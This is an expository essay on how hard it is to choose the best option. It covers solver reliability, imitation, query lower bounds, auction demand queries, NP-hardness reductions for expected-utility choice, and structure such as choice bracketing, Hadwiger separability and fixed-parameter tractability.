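Even a solver that reports a matching bound may be wrong. Hojny and colleagues explain that nearly all solvers round their intermediate results and so can't guarantee their conclusions. SCIP's new exact mode avoids this problem but was about ten times slower than the ordinary mode on benchmark runs. With two hours for each run, it solved 161 to optimality, compared with 342 in the ordinary mode.

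*Efficient and Reliable Hitting-Set Computations for the Implicit Hitting Set Approach* (2025) describes experiments in which logging proofs exposed nine cases, across four problems, where the commercial solver Gurobi wrongly reported a solution as optimal. A version of SCIP that used exact arithmetic and predates the 10.0 release also gave four wrong results. Exact arithmetic doesn't protect against mistakes in the program, which is why Hojny and colleagues want a separate checker. Writing the proofs typically added 11% to the running time, but checking them typically took almost six times as long as solving the problems.

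### Copying a neighbour

Gilboa and colleagues conclude that a household has no practical way to answer "Am I doing the best I can?" but can easily answer "Will I be better off imitating X?" To answer the second question, the household only has to compare two scores, one for what it buys now and one for what X buys. So it makes sense to copy other people even when nobody is uncertain about any facts.

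The argument assumes that finding the best basket is hard but comparing two baskets is easy. If finding the best basket were easy, each household would find its own and could ignore its neighbours. Households also need to be able to compare a neighbour's basket with their own easily, because otherwise they would risk copying a worse one.

Gilboa and colleagues give the example of John, who gave up his morning coffee and newspaper to pay for a car. He disliked taking the bus or train, but he had never asked himself whether he would rather have the coffee or the car until Mary put the question to him. He settled it with one comparison and no new facts, which they call "fact-free learning". John now knows that the car is better than the coffee, but he doesn't know that it is the best use of his money, and he can't be sure of avoiding similar oversights in future.

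They compare a society of such households to a computer with many processors, each trying out one basket. If all the households had the same tastes, one lucky discovery could spread to everyone. Copying can also help when tastes differ, because each household scores its neighbour's basket by its own utility function. But copying can stop too early. If every trader in the market carries pepper and cloves, worth £46, no one will find the £47 pack by looking at what the others carry.

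If people copy because the idea had never occurred to them, as this explanation holds, the first neighbour who has it should matter and the rest should add nothing. Even a made-up story about a neighbour would be enough to prompt copying. Two more familiar explanations, that people copy because they are unsure how good something is or because they want to fit in, predict that people will be more inclined to copy when more of their neighbours have it.

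The formal model of imitation in *Consumer Choice as Constrained Imitation* (Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler, 2015) doesn't fit this argument well. In it, a household uses rules of thumb to exclude some budgets, then averages what others do, giving more weight to households like itself. Suppose its rule is to spend at most 40% on housing. One neighbour spends 50%, which the household treats as 40%, the nearest share it accepts. Another spends 20% and counts for a third as much because she is less similar. The household spends the weighted average, 35%. Ten neighbours with the same budget have more influence than one, which the paper acknowledges wouldn't happen if neighbours only brought ideas to the household's attention. The household also has no complete ranking of budgets, so it often couldn't say whether copying had made it better off.

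The computational argument requires that ability. Gilboa and colleagues assume that the household has an easily applied formula for its utility and no doubt about the result, though they acknowledge psychological evidence that people are poor at predicting how much they will enjoy things. John may find after a month that he misses his coffee more than he minded the bus. If he can't foresee that, he can learn whether Mary's suggestion is an improvement only by trying it.

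## Proving that choosing the best option is hard

A proof that choosing is hard has to rule out every shortcut, including those nobody has thought of yet. Theorists do this in two main ways. In a *black-box* argument, the decision-maker can learn about the utility function only by requesting the scores of individual options, and the theorist counts the requests that any method must make. This requires no unproved assumption, but the result applies only when the decision-maker has no information besides the scores. In a reduction, the decision-maker can read the menu and the utility function in full, and the theorist shows that a fast way of choosing would also give a fast way to solve a problem already known to be NP-hard. Reductions apply to utility functions that can be written down explicitly, but their conclusions usually depend on P ≠ NP.

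### Searching with nothing but scores

Suppose the council with sixty road projects bought its traffic model from a company that keeps the code secret. The council can score any plan but can't see how the model calculates the scores. It tests one plan after another, and each scores 0. While even one plan is untested, the council can't be sure which is best, because that plan might score 1, making it better than the others, or −1, making it worse. Any method that stops early therefore fails on some model that fits the scores so far, so the council may have to test all 2^60 plans. *Enhanced algorithms for Local Search* calls this obvious for every method that makes no random choices.

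Letting the computer make random choices hardly helps. Suppose one of the 2^n plans scores 1 and the others score 0. Bennett, Bernstein and colleagues (1996), in *Strengths and Weaknesses of Quantum Computing*, point out that an ordinary computer can do no better than test different plans at random, which gives it a k/2^n chance of finding the good one in k tests. At a billion tests a second, a year of testing would give the council about a 2.7% chance.

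None of this assumes P ≠ NP. The argument counts only tests, so it would still hold if the council could do unlimited calculations between tests.

A quantum computer needs fewer tests. It can run the model on all the plans at once, in a *superposition* that gives each plan a number called its amplitude. The chance of reading out a plan is the square of its amplitude, and every amplitude starts at 1/√(2^n). In Lov Grover's method, one test flips the sign of the good plan's amplitude, and a further step turns that difference in sign into a difference in size, roughly tripling the amplitude. Each repetition adds about the same amount. After k tests, the chance of success is therefore about 4k²/2^n at first, and about 2^(n/2) tests are enough. Bennett and colleagues prove that no quantum method can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

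*A quantum algorithm for finding the minimum* (Dürr and Høyer, 1996) adapts the method to menus where every option may have a different score. The computer picks an option at random, searches for any option that beats it, and repeats the search from the better option. It finds the best of N options at least half the time within about 22.5√N steps. The council would need about 24 billion steps instead of 1.15 quintillion tests, but every two extra projects would still double the number of steps. The speedup depends on hardware that can correct its errors. *The Complexity of NISQ* (2022) proves that on noisy quantum devices the number of tests again grows almost in proportion to the number of options.

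Most utility functions aren't sealed, and Bennett and colleagues stress that their theorem doesn't rule out quantum computers solving NP problems quickly by looking inside the function. The driver on the street grid can find the best of 118 quadrillion routes because she knows the time for each block, not just the total for each route. Even a sealed function can be easy to maximize if the decision-maker knows its general form. For example, if the council knows that a plan's score is a sum of one term per project, it needs only 61 tests, one for the plan that funds nothing and one for each plan that funds a single project.

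Learning how good the best option is can also take far fewer tests than finding a good one. Peng and Rubinstein (2025), in *A Near Linear Query Lower Bound for Submodular Maximization*, consider someone who must select k of n items. If a selection's score is the sum of its items' values, she can estimate the best score with about n/k tests, ignoring logarithmic factors, but finding a selection that is approximately as good takes close to n. A firm hiring 100 of 10,000 applicants would need hundreds of tests for the estimate and thousands to find the selection. If the items have diminishing returns, so that each adds less when she already has others, even the estimate takes close to n tests.

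### Asking for values and asking for choices

Auctioneers often face sealed utility functions, because they can't directly observe how a bidder values things. In a *combinatorial auction*, people bid for bundles of items. Blumrosen and Nisan (2005), in *On the Computational Power of Iterative Auctions I*, compare several questions that an auctioneer might ask. In a *value query*, the auctioneer names a bundle and the bidder scores it by saying what it is worth to her. In a *demand query*, the auctioneer sets a price for each item and the bidder chooses the bundle whose value to her exceeds its price by the most.

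Suppose the auctioneer is selling sixty stamps. A collector values any set of them at £2 a stamp, except for one set of thirty, which is worth £62 to her because it completes a page of her album. The auctioneer knows such a set exists, but not which one it is. If he asks only for values, he won't find it until he happens to name it, and there are about 118 quadrillion sets of thirty. A single demand query with every stamp priced at £2.01 reveals it, because the special set costs £60.30 and leaves her £1.70 better off, while any other set costs more than it is worth to her. This is Blumrosen and Nisan's proof that replacing one demand query can take exponentially many value queries. Like the council's example, it doesn't depend on P ≠ NP.

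The auctioneer can replace a value query with a modest number of demand queries. To find what three stamps are worth together, he first prices every other stamp too high for her to buy and finds the highest price at which she would buy the first. He then makes the first stamp free and finds the highest price at which she would add the second, and does the same for the third with the first two free. The three prices add up to the value of the set. If values are whole pounds below £1,024, he can find each price by halving the range ten times, so finding the value of all sixty stamps takes only 600 demand queries. Camara's proof that good choices reveal scores uses the same idea, with probabilities in place of prices.

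Demand queries can even help solve linear programs that are too long to write out. One such program, which auctioneers use to decide who gets what, has a variable for every pairing of a bidder with a bundle. Its dual has only a price for each item and a cap for each bidder, but it has a constraint for every pairing. Each constraint says that the bidder's gain from the bundle, meaning its value to her minus its price, can't exceed her cap. The auctioneer can check all of a bidder's constraints by asking which bundle she would choose at those prices. No other bundle gives her a larger gain, so if her gain from this one is within the cap, all her constraints hold.

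The bidder still has to work out her answer to a demand query. Feige and Vondrák (2010), in *The Submodular Welfare Problem with Demand Queries*, remark that this is NP-hard for some very natural utility functions, even though economists find it natural to assume that people know what they want at given prices. One example is a function that counts how many different needs a bundle covers. Feige and Jozeph (2014), in *Demand Queries with Preprocessing*, add that even an approximate answer can be NP-hard to find, but show that a bidder can guarantee better approximations if she has exponential time to study her utility function before she hears the prices.

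Some auctions are designed so that bidders do best by being honest, but this can depend on their ability to find their best option. *Implementation in Advised Strategies* (Cai, Thomas and Weinberg, 2019) makes this criticism of auctions in which the seller posts prices and bidders pick what they want. When items have diminishing returns, the best guarantees for these auctions assume that each bidder solves an NP-hard problem.

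The same problem arises outside auctions. Feldman (2025), in *Combinatorial Contract Design*, considers an agent who chooses which tasks to do on a project in return for a share of the proceeds. If his share is 20%, a task that costs him £100 in effort is worth doing only if it adds at least £500 to the proceeds. He is like a shopper who sees a price of £500 on that task, so finding the best set of tasks amounts to answering a demand query. An employer who predicts that he will choose the best set assumes that he can answer this query, which is realistic for some kinds of project but not in general.

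Black-box bounds can't explain why demand queries are hard for a bidder who knows her own utility function. *On the Hardness of Welfare Maximization in Combinatorial Auctions with Submodular Valuations* (2012) places two kinds of hardness result at opposite ends of a spectrum. At one end, utilities can be arbitrarily complicated and computing power is unlimited. At the other, utilities have very short descriptions and the method must run in polynomial time, and proving hardness there requires a reduction.

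### Turning a logic problem into a menu

Camara starts from a problem called MAX 2-SAT. It resembles 3-SAT, but each condition, or *clause*, joins only two variables or their negations, and the task is to set the variables so that as many clauses as possible hold. Garey and colleagues showed in 1976 that this is NP-hard. (There is a fast way to find out whether all the clauses can hold at once. The difficulty comes from lists where some of them must fail.)

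Take three variables and four clauses:

1. v1 or v2
2. not v1 or v3
3. not v2 or not v3
4. not v1 or not v3

We can turn this into a menu for a café that needs one delivery of bread each morning and throws away any extra. Its utility is 1 if at least one baker delivers and 0 if none does, so it equals the largest component of the outcome. The café buys from three bakers, one for each variable, and each baker offers a "true" contract and a "false" contract. The roads are in one of four equally likely conditions, one for each clause. A contract brings bread in a given road condition if setting the baker's variable to the contract's value is enough to make that condition's clause true.

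| Contract | Condition 1 | Condition 2 | Condition 3 | Condition 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baker 1, true | bread | – | – | – |
| Baker 1, false | – | bread | – | bread |
| Baker 2, true | bread | – | – | – |
| Baker 2, false | – | – | bread | – |
| Baker 3, true | – | bread | – | – |
| Baker 3, false | – | – | bread | bread |

The café has eight options. If it signs the true contract with every baker, it gets bread only in conditions 1 and 2, so that option scores 1/2. If it signs the false contract with the first and third bakers and the true contract with the second, it gets bread in all four conditions, so that option scores 1. The other six options each fail in one condition and score 3/4.

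An option's score is the share of clauses that hold under the matching setting of the variables. The best option therefore gives the best setting, which is v1 false, v2 true and v3 false. The café couldn't have found this option by considering each baker alone, because the second baker's two contracts each bring bread in one of the four conditions. The true contract is better only because the other two bakers already cover condition 3 but not condition 1.

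The translation works the same way at any size. With n variables and m clauses, the menu has n bakers, two contracts for each and m equally likely road conditions. The table has 2nm entries, so sixty variables and 200 clauses need 24,000, which a computer can write out quickly. Scoring an option is also quick, since the computer only has to check whether any signed contract brings bread in each condition. But if the café could find the best option on every such menu in polynomial time, anyone could solve MAX 2-SAT in polynomial time by translating the clauses into contracts and reading the answer off the café's choice, and P would equal NP.

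### Adapting the translation to another utility function

Suppose the decision-maker's utility is instead the square of the total, (x1 + x2 + …)². The old menu no longer works, because a clause with both parts true has a total of 2 and a utility of 4, while a clause with only one part true has a utility of 1. A decision-maker could then prefer making both parts of one clause true to making three other clauses true.

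Camara fixes this by splitting each clause's state into three equally likely states, one for each way the clause can hold: both parts are true, only the first is, or only the second is. In each state, a decision pays out if its variable agrees with what that state describes. The payout is 1 in the last two states and a smaller amount, g, in the "both true" state. The decision-maker's utility then depends on which parts are true, as follows.

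| What is true | State "both" | State "only first" | State "only second" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both parts | (2g)² | 1 | 1 | (4g² + 2)/3 |
| First part only | g² | 4 | 0 | (g² + 4)/3 |
| Second part only | g² | 0 | 4 | (g² + 4)/3 |
| Neither part | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2/3 |

The first three averages must be equal so that a clause counts the same however it comes to hold. This requires 4g² + 2 = g² + 4, which gives g = √(2/3), or about 0.816. A clause that holds then contributes 14/9 and one that fails contributes 6/9, so the best option again makes as many clauses hold as possible. Since g has infinitely many decimals, the menu uses a rounded value, with enough decimals to keep rounding errors smaller than the effect of one clause. The number of decimals needed grows with the logarithm of the number of clauses.

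For his general theorem, Camara needs a translation for every utility function that treats the decisions alike and isn't a sum of separate terms. For any such function, he shows that there are amounts a and b for which u(a, a) + u(b, b) differs from u(a, b) + u(b, a), with the other components held fixed. If the first sum is larger, as it is for the square of the total, he translates from MAX 2-SAT. If it is smaller, as it is for an investor who dislikes risk and cares about her total income, he translates from MIN 2-SAT, where the task is to make as few clauses hold as possible. The first sum is also smaller when utility equals the largest component, but the café example shows that a simpler translation from MAX 2-SAT works there too.

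### A shopper who faces no risk

The café's problem is hard because the café must sign the contracts before it knows the state of the roads. The consumer problem that Gilboa and colleagues study has no uncertainty, and its difficulty comes from a budget. They prove that it is NP-complete by a reduction from *set cover*, the problem of deciding whether a limited number of given sets can together contain everything on a list.

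Suppose a clinic needs interpreters for Arabic, French, Hindi and Polish, and can hire at most two. Dina speaks Arabic and French, Emil speaks French and Hindi, and Farah speaks Hindi and Polish. To turn this into a shopping problem, let each interpreter be a product that costs £1, and give the shopper £2. Her utility is calculated by counting the products in her basket that cover each language, then multiplying the four counts together. Dina and Farah give 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 1. Dina and Emil give 1 × 2 × 1 × 0 = 0, because neither speaks Polish. The shopper can reach a utility of at least 1 exactly when the clinic can cover all its languages with at most two interpreters. The clinic's problem is an example of set cover, and a fast method for every shopping problem of this kind would solve every set-cover problem quickly too.

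This utility function has properties that textbooks on consumer theory usually assume. It is continuous, it never falls when the shopper gets more of a product, and a mixture of two baskets is never worse than the worse of the two. The shopper's problem is hard because products come in whole units. If she could buy fractions of them, standard optimization methods would quickly get her as close to the best basket as she liked.

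One might object that this reduction uses a different utility function for each clinic, while a real shopper has only one, which may be trivial to maximize. For example, someone who cares only about coffee should spend everything on coffee. Gilboa and colleagues reply that in consumer theory the utility function also has to encode what each product does, so it changes whenever new products come onto the market. The objection doesn't apply to Camara's theorem, because there the utility function stays fixed, as either the largest component or the square of the total, and only the menu varies.

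### Common mistakes

The most common mistake, which Gilboa and colleagues warn against, is to treat the number of options as proof that choosing the best one is hard. The collector choosing thirty of sixty stamps has exactly as many options as the driver choosing which thirty of her sixty blocks go north. Yet the driver can find her best route with pencil and paper, while the collector's special set is hard to find from values alone.

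Even when choosing the best option is provably hard, some methods may be faster than trying every option. Camara's theorem rules out polynomial-time methods if P ≠ NP, but many running times lie between polynomial and exponential. The theorem is therefore weaker than his claim that, unless utility is a sum of separate terms, brute-force search is "effectively the best we can do".

Another mistake is to do the reduction in the wrong direction. Suppose someone wants to show that alphabetizing names is hard. He places each name on a circle according to its spelling, so that the shortest tour of the points visits them in alphabetical order. He has turned sorting into a travelling salesman problem, which is NP-hard, but this shows only that a fast method for the travelling salesman problem would also sort names. To prove that sorting is hard, he would have to translate every travelling salesman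 problem into a sorting problem. The translation must also be quick, because a slow one could solve the travelling salesman problem itself.

Finally, a proof can be correct but concern menus that the decision-maker never faces. If choosing is hard on one family of menus, it is also hard on every family that contains it, but it may be easy on a smaller one. The café's problem is hard only if the number of road conditions can grow. If there are always four, a café with sixty bakers can consider them one at a time and record which of the 16 possible sets of conditions the contracts considered so far could cover, which takes fewer than 2,000 steps. Similarly, a clinic that can afford only two interpreters out of sixty has only 1,770 pairs to check.

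Camara's theorem needs all product menus with two choices per decision, but no other menus. Camara accepts that an economist might defend the assumption that people optimize by showing that choosing is tractable on the menus in her model, and he recommends that economists check this. But he doesn't think this is enough, because an algorithm that does well on those menus may be slower or choose worse on others. The economist would still have to explain why people would have specialized in the menus she happens to study.

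## Finding structure that makes the best option easy to find

Several kinds of structure can make choosing easy. The simplest to look for is that the decisions don't affect each other.

### Decisions that don't interact

Suppose that, with the rest of the council's plan held fixed, the plan scores 0 with neither of two road projects, 5 with only the first, 4 with only the second and 9 with both. The scores for neither and both add up to 9, and so do the scores for each road alone. Each road therefore adds the same amount whether or not the council builds the other. The plan might instead score 12 with both roads because they form a through route, or 6 because they serve the same suburb. In either case the two sums would differ and the roads would interact.

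If every pair of decisions passes this test, for every choice in those decisions and every version of the rest of the plan, the utility function is *additively separable*:

u(x) = u_1(x_1) + u_2(x_2) + … + u_n(x_n)

The council can then judge each project alone. The farmer can compare sixty averages, one for each crop on each field, instead of 3.5 billion planting plans. This works even if one storm would ruin several fields at once.

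The shortcut also requires a product menu, meaning one that allows every combination of the individual choices. The trader's utility is a sum too, but the weight limit rules out some combinations of sacks, and this restriction alone makes her problem NP-hard.

Economists call it *narrow choice bracketing* when what someone picks in one decision depends only on the options in that decision. Camara shows that people who maximize expected utility behave this way on product menus exactly when their utility function is additively separable. His Theorem 1 identifies who must behave this way. It concerns a decision-maker who may face any menu of two lotteries and any product menu, and whose choices meet three conditions:

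- They maximize expected utility for some continuous utility function.
- An algorithm can produce them in polynomial time.
- They are symmetric, so relabelling the decisions would not change them.

If P ≠ NP, her utility function must then be additively separable, symmetric and efficiently computable. Conversely, anyone with an additively separable and efficiently computable utility function can choose the best option from every product menu in polynomial time.

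### Why the investor must be risk-neutral

The theorem also applies to an investor who cares only about her total income, so that her utility is f(x_1 + x_2 + …) for some function f. If we set f(0) to zero, the test with four scores requires f(a + b) = f(a) + f(b) for all amounts a and b. So £200 must be worth exactly twice as much to her as £100, and the graph of f must be a straight line. She is then risk-neutral, meaning she is indifferent between £100 for certain and an even chance of £200 or nothing. Camara concludes that an investor of this kind who isn't risk-neutral must fail to maximize expected utility on some menus.

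Rescaling the utility function doesn't avoid the problem. For example, a shopper whose utility is the product of the quantities of two goods might take its logarithm, which turns the product into a sum. Both versions rank baskets the same way when nothing is uncertain, but they can rank lotteries differently. A lottery with an even chance of one unit of each good or three units of each has an average product of 5, so she prefers it to two units of each for certain, which has a product of 4. With logarithms, the lottery averages log 3 and the certain basket scores log 4, so she would choose the certain basket.

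The theorem concerns contracts that investors must take or leave whole, so its conclusion is less drastic for real investors than it sounds. Finding the best portfolio is easy for a risk-averse investor who can put any fraction of her savings into each of sixty funds and has a list of scenarios for their returns. She can mix any two available portfolios, and an equal mixture scores at least as high as the average of their scores. A portfolio that no small change can improve is therefore the best, and standard convex optimization methods quickly get as close to it as she likes.

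### What bracketing can cost

Bracketing is always quick on a product menu, but it can lead to bad choices when decisions interact. In one of Camara's examples, a shopper can eat only one fruit before the rest spoils, and doesn't mind which. For each of two kinds of fruit, she must choose between a contract that delivers if a coin lands heads and one that delivers if the same coin toss lands tails. She does best by picking heads for one fruit and tails for the other, which guarantees her something to eat. If she considers each fruit alone, both contracts look equally good, so she may pick heads twice and go hungry half the time. If the tails contracts delivered slightly smaller fruit, she would always make this mistake.

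In 1981, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to make two choices at once. One was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of gaining $1,000, and the other was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Most people took the sure gain and the risky loss. Together these give a 25% chance of gaining $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The other two options together give a 25% chance of gaining $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is $10 better in either case.

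People who choose this way could still count as maximizing expected utility in Camara's sense, because his definition lets utility depend on which decision the money came from. Theorem 1 therefore supports bracketing less than it may seem to. It shows that bracketing is the only way to be both tractable and consistent when choices are symmetric, but the resulting choices may maximize a utility function the person would reject on reflection.

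Narrow bracketing is common in the laboratory. *Revealing Choice Bracketing* (2020) compares subjects' choices with several models and classifies 68–78% of them as narrow bracketers, depending on the experiment. Only 6–13% bracketed broadly, considering their decisions jointly, and 3–9% were somewhere in between. Camara offers his theorem as a foundation for such findings, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Tversky and Kahneman's subjects had only four combinations to compare, few enough to check by hand in a minute. Perhaps people bracket small problems out of a habit formed on large ones, but the theorem doesn't show this.

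### Larger brackets

If some decisions interact, we can try sorting them into groups that don't affect each other. Camara describes a shopper with eight products in four brackets: cereal, milk and jam; napkins; beef and chicken; apples and oranges. Jam may be worth more to her if she also buys cereal, but not if she also buys napkins. She either buys each product or doesn't, so there are 256 possible baskets. If she takes one bracket at a time, she has to score only 8 + 2 + 4 + 4 = 18 combinations.

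This stays tractable as long as the largest bracket grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of decisions. A bracket of ten products has 1,024 combinations, so a shopper with 1,000 products in a hundred such brackets has about 102,000 combinations to score. If she needed ten brackets of a hundred products, each bracket would have 2^100 combinations, a 31-digit number.

Other problems split into separate groups only after the decision-maker has fixed one central decision. In another of Camara's examples, someone is choosing where to live and what to buy. The purchases don't affect each other directly, but their value depends on the city. The table gives illustrative values, with costs subtracted.

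| | Los Angeles | Chicago |
|---|---|---|
| Living there | 12 | 10 |
| Petrol | 6 | 2 |
| Swimsuit | 3 | 1 |
| Snow boots | −2 | 5 |

She solves this by *backward induction*, starting with the decisions she will carry out last. If she lived in Los Angeles, she would buy petrol and a swimsuit but no boots, for a total of 21. In Chicago she would buy all three, for a total of 18. She compares the two totals and moves to Los Angeles. With forty products she would need eighty yes-or-no judgements and one comparison, although there would be about 2.2 trillion possible plans.

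She couldn't have decided about the boots without thinking about petrol. If petrol became unavailable, Los Angeles would be worth 15 and Chicago 16, so she would move to Chicago and buy boots.

The same idea works for a chain of decisions. Suppose the farmer's twenty fields lie along a river, and each crop affects only the next field downstream. For each crop he might plant in the second field, he finds the best crop for the first. He does the same for the third field, using the totals he just found, and continues to the last field. He compares nine sums at each of the nineteen borders, or 171 in all. The driver on the street grid found her quickest route in much the same way.

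Camara calls the general method *dynamic choice bracketing*. The decision-maker takes the decisions in some order. For each one, she works out her best choice under every combination of choices in the later decisions that affect it, either directly or through earlier choices she has left conditional. The current decision and those later ones form a bracket. As with fixed brackets, the method is tractable if the size of the largest bracket grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of decisions.

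### Drawing the interactions

Camara's *inseparability graph* has a dot for each decision and a line between any two that interact. Formally, there is no line between decisions i and j if we can write the utility function as the sum of two parts, one that ignores x_i and one that ignores x_j. The grocery shopper's graph has a triangle for the breakfast foods, a lone dot for the napkins and two separate pairs of items, each joined by a line. The graph for someone choosing a city is a star, with the city in the middle.

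Camara measures how entangled a graph is by its *Hadwiger number*. We may delete dots and lines, and we may merge two dots joined by a line into one dot that keeps the lines of both. The Hadwiger number is the largest number of dots that we can end up with such that every two are joined. For example, take six fields around a lake, each interacting only with its two neighbours. Merging them in pairs leaves three dots, all joined to each other, and no sequence of merges leaves four, so the number is 3. It is also 3 for the groceries, and 2 for the star and the river. (Camara's paper gives 1 for the star, but two dots joined by a line already meet his definition.)

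A utility function is *Hadwiger separable* if the Hadwiger number of its graph grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of decisions. The only symmetric utility functions that meet this condition are additively separable, because if any two decisions interact, every two do. For example, with n assets, the utility function of a risk-averse investor who cares about total income has a graph with a line between every two dots, so its Hadwiger number is n.

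Theorems 2 and 3 drop the symmetry condition and use a weaker notion of tractability, in which the algorithm may consult *advice*, a text of polynomial length that can depend on the length of the menu's description but not on which menu it is. By Theorem 2, if choices maximize expected utility and are tractable in this weaker sense, the utility function is Hadwiger separable and efficiently computable with advice. This result assumes a nonuniform exponential time hypothesis, under which no algorithm solves 3-SAT in subexponential time even with such advice. Theorem 3 is a partial converse. If a utility function has both properties, maximizing its expected value on product menus is tractable with advice.

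Neither theorem can be relied on as stated today. The assumption behind Theorem 2 was refuted along with the exponential time hypothesis in October 2026, but part of the theorem survives. Camara shows that a fast method of choosing would also solve MAX 2-SAT problems with as many variables as the Hadwiger number. If that number grows at least as fast as some fixed power of n, such as √n, then choosing is intractable unless every NP problem has a polynomial-time method with advice, which few theorists believe. It remains open whether choosing can be tractable when the number grows faster than the logarithm of n but more slowly than any fixed power of n.

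Theorem 3 seems too strong. It implies that choosing crops is tractable when the farmer's fields form a rectangular grid of any size and each field interacts with its neighbours on all four sides. Such a grid has a Hadwiger number of at most 4, because five dots that are all joined to each other can't be drawn on flat paper without crossing lines, and merging neighbours never creates a crossing. But a menu can include weather in which only two neighbouring fields yield anything. By setting the yields in such weather, we can make matching crops better than different ones, worse, or equally good for any two neighbours. Francisco Barahona proved in 1982, for a model of magnets, that finding the best arrangement on a grid like this is NP-hard when each site also has a bias of its own.

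Bracket size is a safer test. If the farmer works through a grid of four fields by five, row by row, he needs a plan for each combination of crops along the boundary between the fields he has dealt with and the rest. The boundary has four fields, so there are only 81 combinations, which is easy. On a grid of twenty by twenty, the boundary has twenty fields and 3.5 billion combinations, as many as there were plans for the whole original farm. A graph's *treewidth* measures the size of this boundary when the fields are taken in the best possible order. Camara presents his algorithm as an improvement on methods that need the treewidth to be small, but on the grid the real limit seems to be where those methods stop working.

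In the abstract of a 2024 talk, Camara says that tractable choices that satisfy the expected utility axioms are "indistinguishable from choice bracketing". Theorem 1 supports this for symmetric choices. For other choices, the evidence now supports only the weaker claim that if a person's choices are tractable and satisfy the axioms, interactions can't be spread too densely across their decisions.

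### Items that help or hinder each other

Whether interactions make choosing hard also depends on whether they raise or lower the value of a combination. Van Rooij, Stege and Kadlec (2005) show this in *Sources of complexity in subset choice*, which examines how people choose any number of items from a list, such as pizza toppings. One imaginary customer scores pepperoni at 8, salami at 9, ham at 7 and pineapple at 2. Adding these values would make pepperoni and salami a better pair than ham and pineapple. But she scores pepperoni and salami at only 10 together because they taste alike, and ham and pineapple at 14 because they bring out each other's flavour.

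In the natural model, each topping has a value and each pair has a bonus or penalty. Peter Fishburn and Irving LaValle showed in 1996 that finding the best selection in this model is NP-hard. Van Rooij and colleagues ask which restrictions would make it easier.

Allowing only penalties doesn't make the problem easy, even if every item is worth 1 and every clash subtracts 1. If a selection contains two clashing items, dropping one of them loses 1 and removes at least 1 in penalties, so some best selection has no clashes. Finding a best selection without clashes is the same as finding the largest group of guests who are all strangers to each other, which is NP-hard. Coarse tastes don't make the problem easy either, since people here distinguish only good items from bad ones and pairs that clash from pairs that don't.

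Allowing only bonuses does make the best option easier to find. Suppose each item costs 1 and each matching pair earns 1. A connected group of k items has at least k matching pairs if some of those pairs form a closed loop, and exactly k − 1 otherwise. The chooser should therefore take every connected group that contains a loop and leave the rest. Van Rooij and colleagues leave open what happens when costs and bonuses vary, but J. M. W. Rhys had already solved a problem of this kind in 1970. In his problem, a firm must decide which machines to buy when each job needs a particular combination of them, and a fast method for network flows finds the most profitable set.

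A limit on the number of items can make this easy problem hard again, even though it leaves fewer options. If the chooser must take exactly six items, the most she can earn is 15 − 6 = 9, and only if every pair among them matches. So finding the best selection of a required size would also answer the question about groups of mutual friends, which is NP-hard when the size can be any number.

### When only one number has to be small

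For some NP-hard problems, solving time grows exponentially with only one feature of the input, which may be small in practice. Theorists call a problem *fixed-parameter tractable* for a feature k if some method solves it in f(k) × n^a steps, where n is the size of the input, f can be any function of k, and a is a constant. Van Rooij and colleagues compare running times for fifty items and k = 8, allowing a tenth of a second per step. A method that takes 2^k × n steps finishes in 21 minutes, one that takes n^k steps needs about 120,000 years, and one that takes 2^n steps needs 3.5 million years.

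Suppose a host has invited fifty people and scores the evening as the number of guests minus the number of pairs who quarrel. She wants to raise the score by 8. She looks for a guest with at least two quarrels, whose removal would raise the score, and for someone that guest quarrels with. Some guest list with the best score leaves out at least one of the two, so she tries removing each one separately, skipping either person whose removal wouldn't raise the score, and repeats the search with the remaining guests. Every removal adds at least one point, so she reaches her target within eight removals if she can reach it, and she has at most 2^8 = 256 sequences to follow.

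She can't use this method if she starts with an empty room and looks for a group that scores at least 8. Van Rooij and colleagues show that this problem is not fixed-parameter tractable when the parameter is the target score, unless a standard conjecture about such problems is false. This result challenges Simon's idea that people cope by settling for something good enough, because accepting a modest score doesn't make the search easy in general, but looking only for a modest improvement on what one already has can make it easy.

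The host's method still works if some quarrels are worse than others. But if some guests are more welcome than others, a small target for improvement is no longer enough, and the value of the most welcome guest must also be small.

### Greedy choices and small numbers

When a limit prevents the decision-maker from considering each item separately, it may still be safe to be greedy. The engineer who wants to connect towns as cheaply as possible can take the cheapest cable, then the next cheapest that doesn't close a loop, and so on, without ever having to undo a choice. This works whatever the cables cost, because sets of cables without loops have two properties. Removing a cable from such a set never creates a loop, and whenever one such set has more cables than another, some cable from the larger set can join the smaller without closing a loop. Sets with these properties form a *matroid*.

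The trader's loads don't form a matroid. Cinnamon and ginger make a load of two sacks and pepper makes a load of one, but neither cinnamon nor ginger fits in the pack with the pepper. That is why she would miss the best load if she started with the pepper.

When each item has a price, a bidder's best bundle is easy to find if her preferences satisfy *gross substitutes*, a condition Alexander Kelso and Vincent Crawford introduced in 1982. Under this condition, when some prices rise, she still wants the items she had chosen whose prices stayed the same. She can then find her best bundle by repeatedly adding the item whose extra value most exceeds its price, until no item is worth adding. Someone who needs only one of sixty flats satisfies the condition, but someone buying shoes singly doesn't, because if the left shoe becomes too expensive, she no longer wants the right one.

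The trader can use another method because her sacks weigh whole numbers of kilos. She considers them one at a time and keeps a list of the best value she could fit into a pack of each size from 0 to 10 kg. After the pepper and the cinnamon, the best value is £24 for 5 kg and £30 for 10 kg. The ginger weighs 5 kg and is worth £23, so she can add it to the best 5 kg load and replace the £30 with £47. No later sack improves on £47.

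With sixty sacks she would fill in only 660 entries. But if she weighed the sacks to the gram, the list would have 10,001 sizes instead of 11, and each further decimal place would make it ten times as long. The method is fast for small numbers, but it doesn't show that the knapsack problem is in P, because the time grows with the size of the numbers while the description length grows only with the number of digits.

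### Looking for structure in someone's purchases

Anyone who can score options can use the four-score test to find an interaction, and a single failure proves that one exists. But economists usually have only records of purchases and prices. They routinely assume a weaker kind of separability, in which a shopper's ranking of one group of goods, such as groceries, doesn't depend on what else she buys. Without this assumption, economists studying supermarket purchases would also have to account for the shopper's rent, holidays and working hours.

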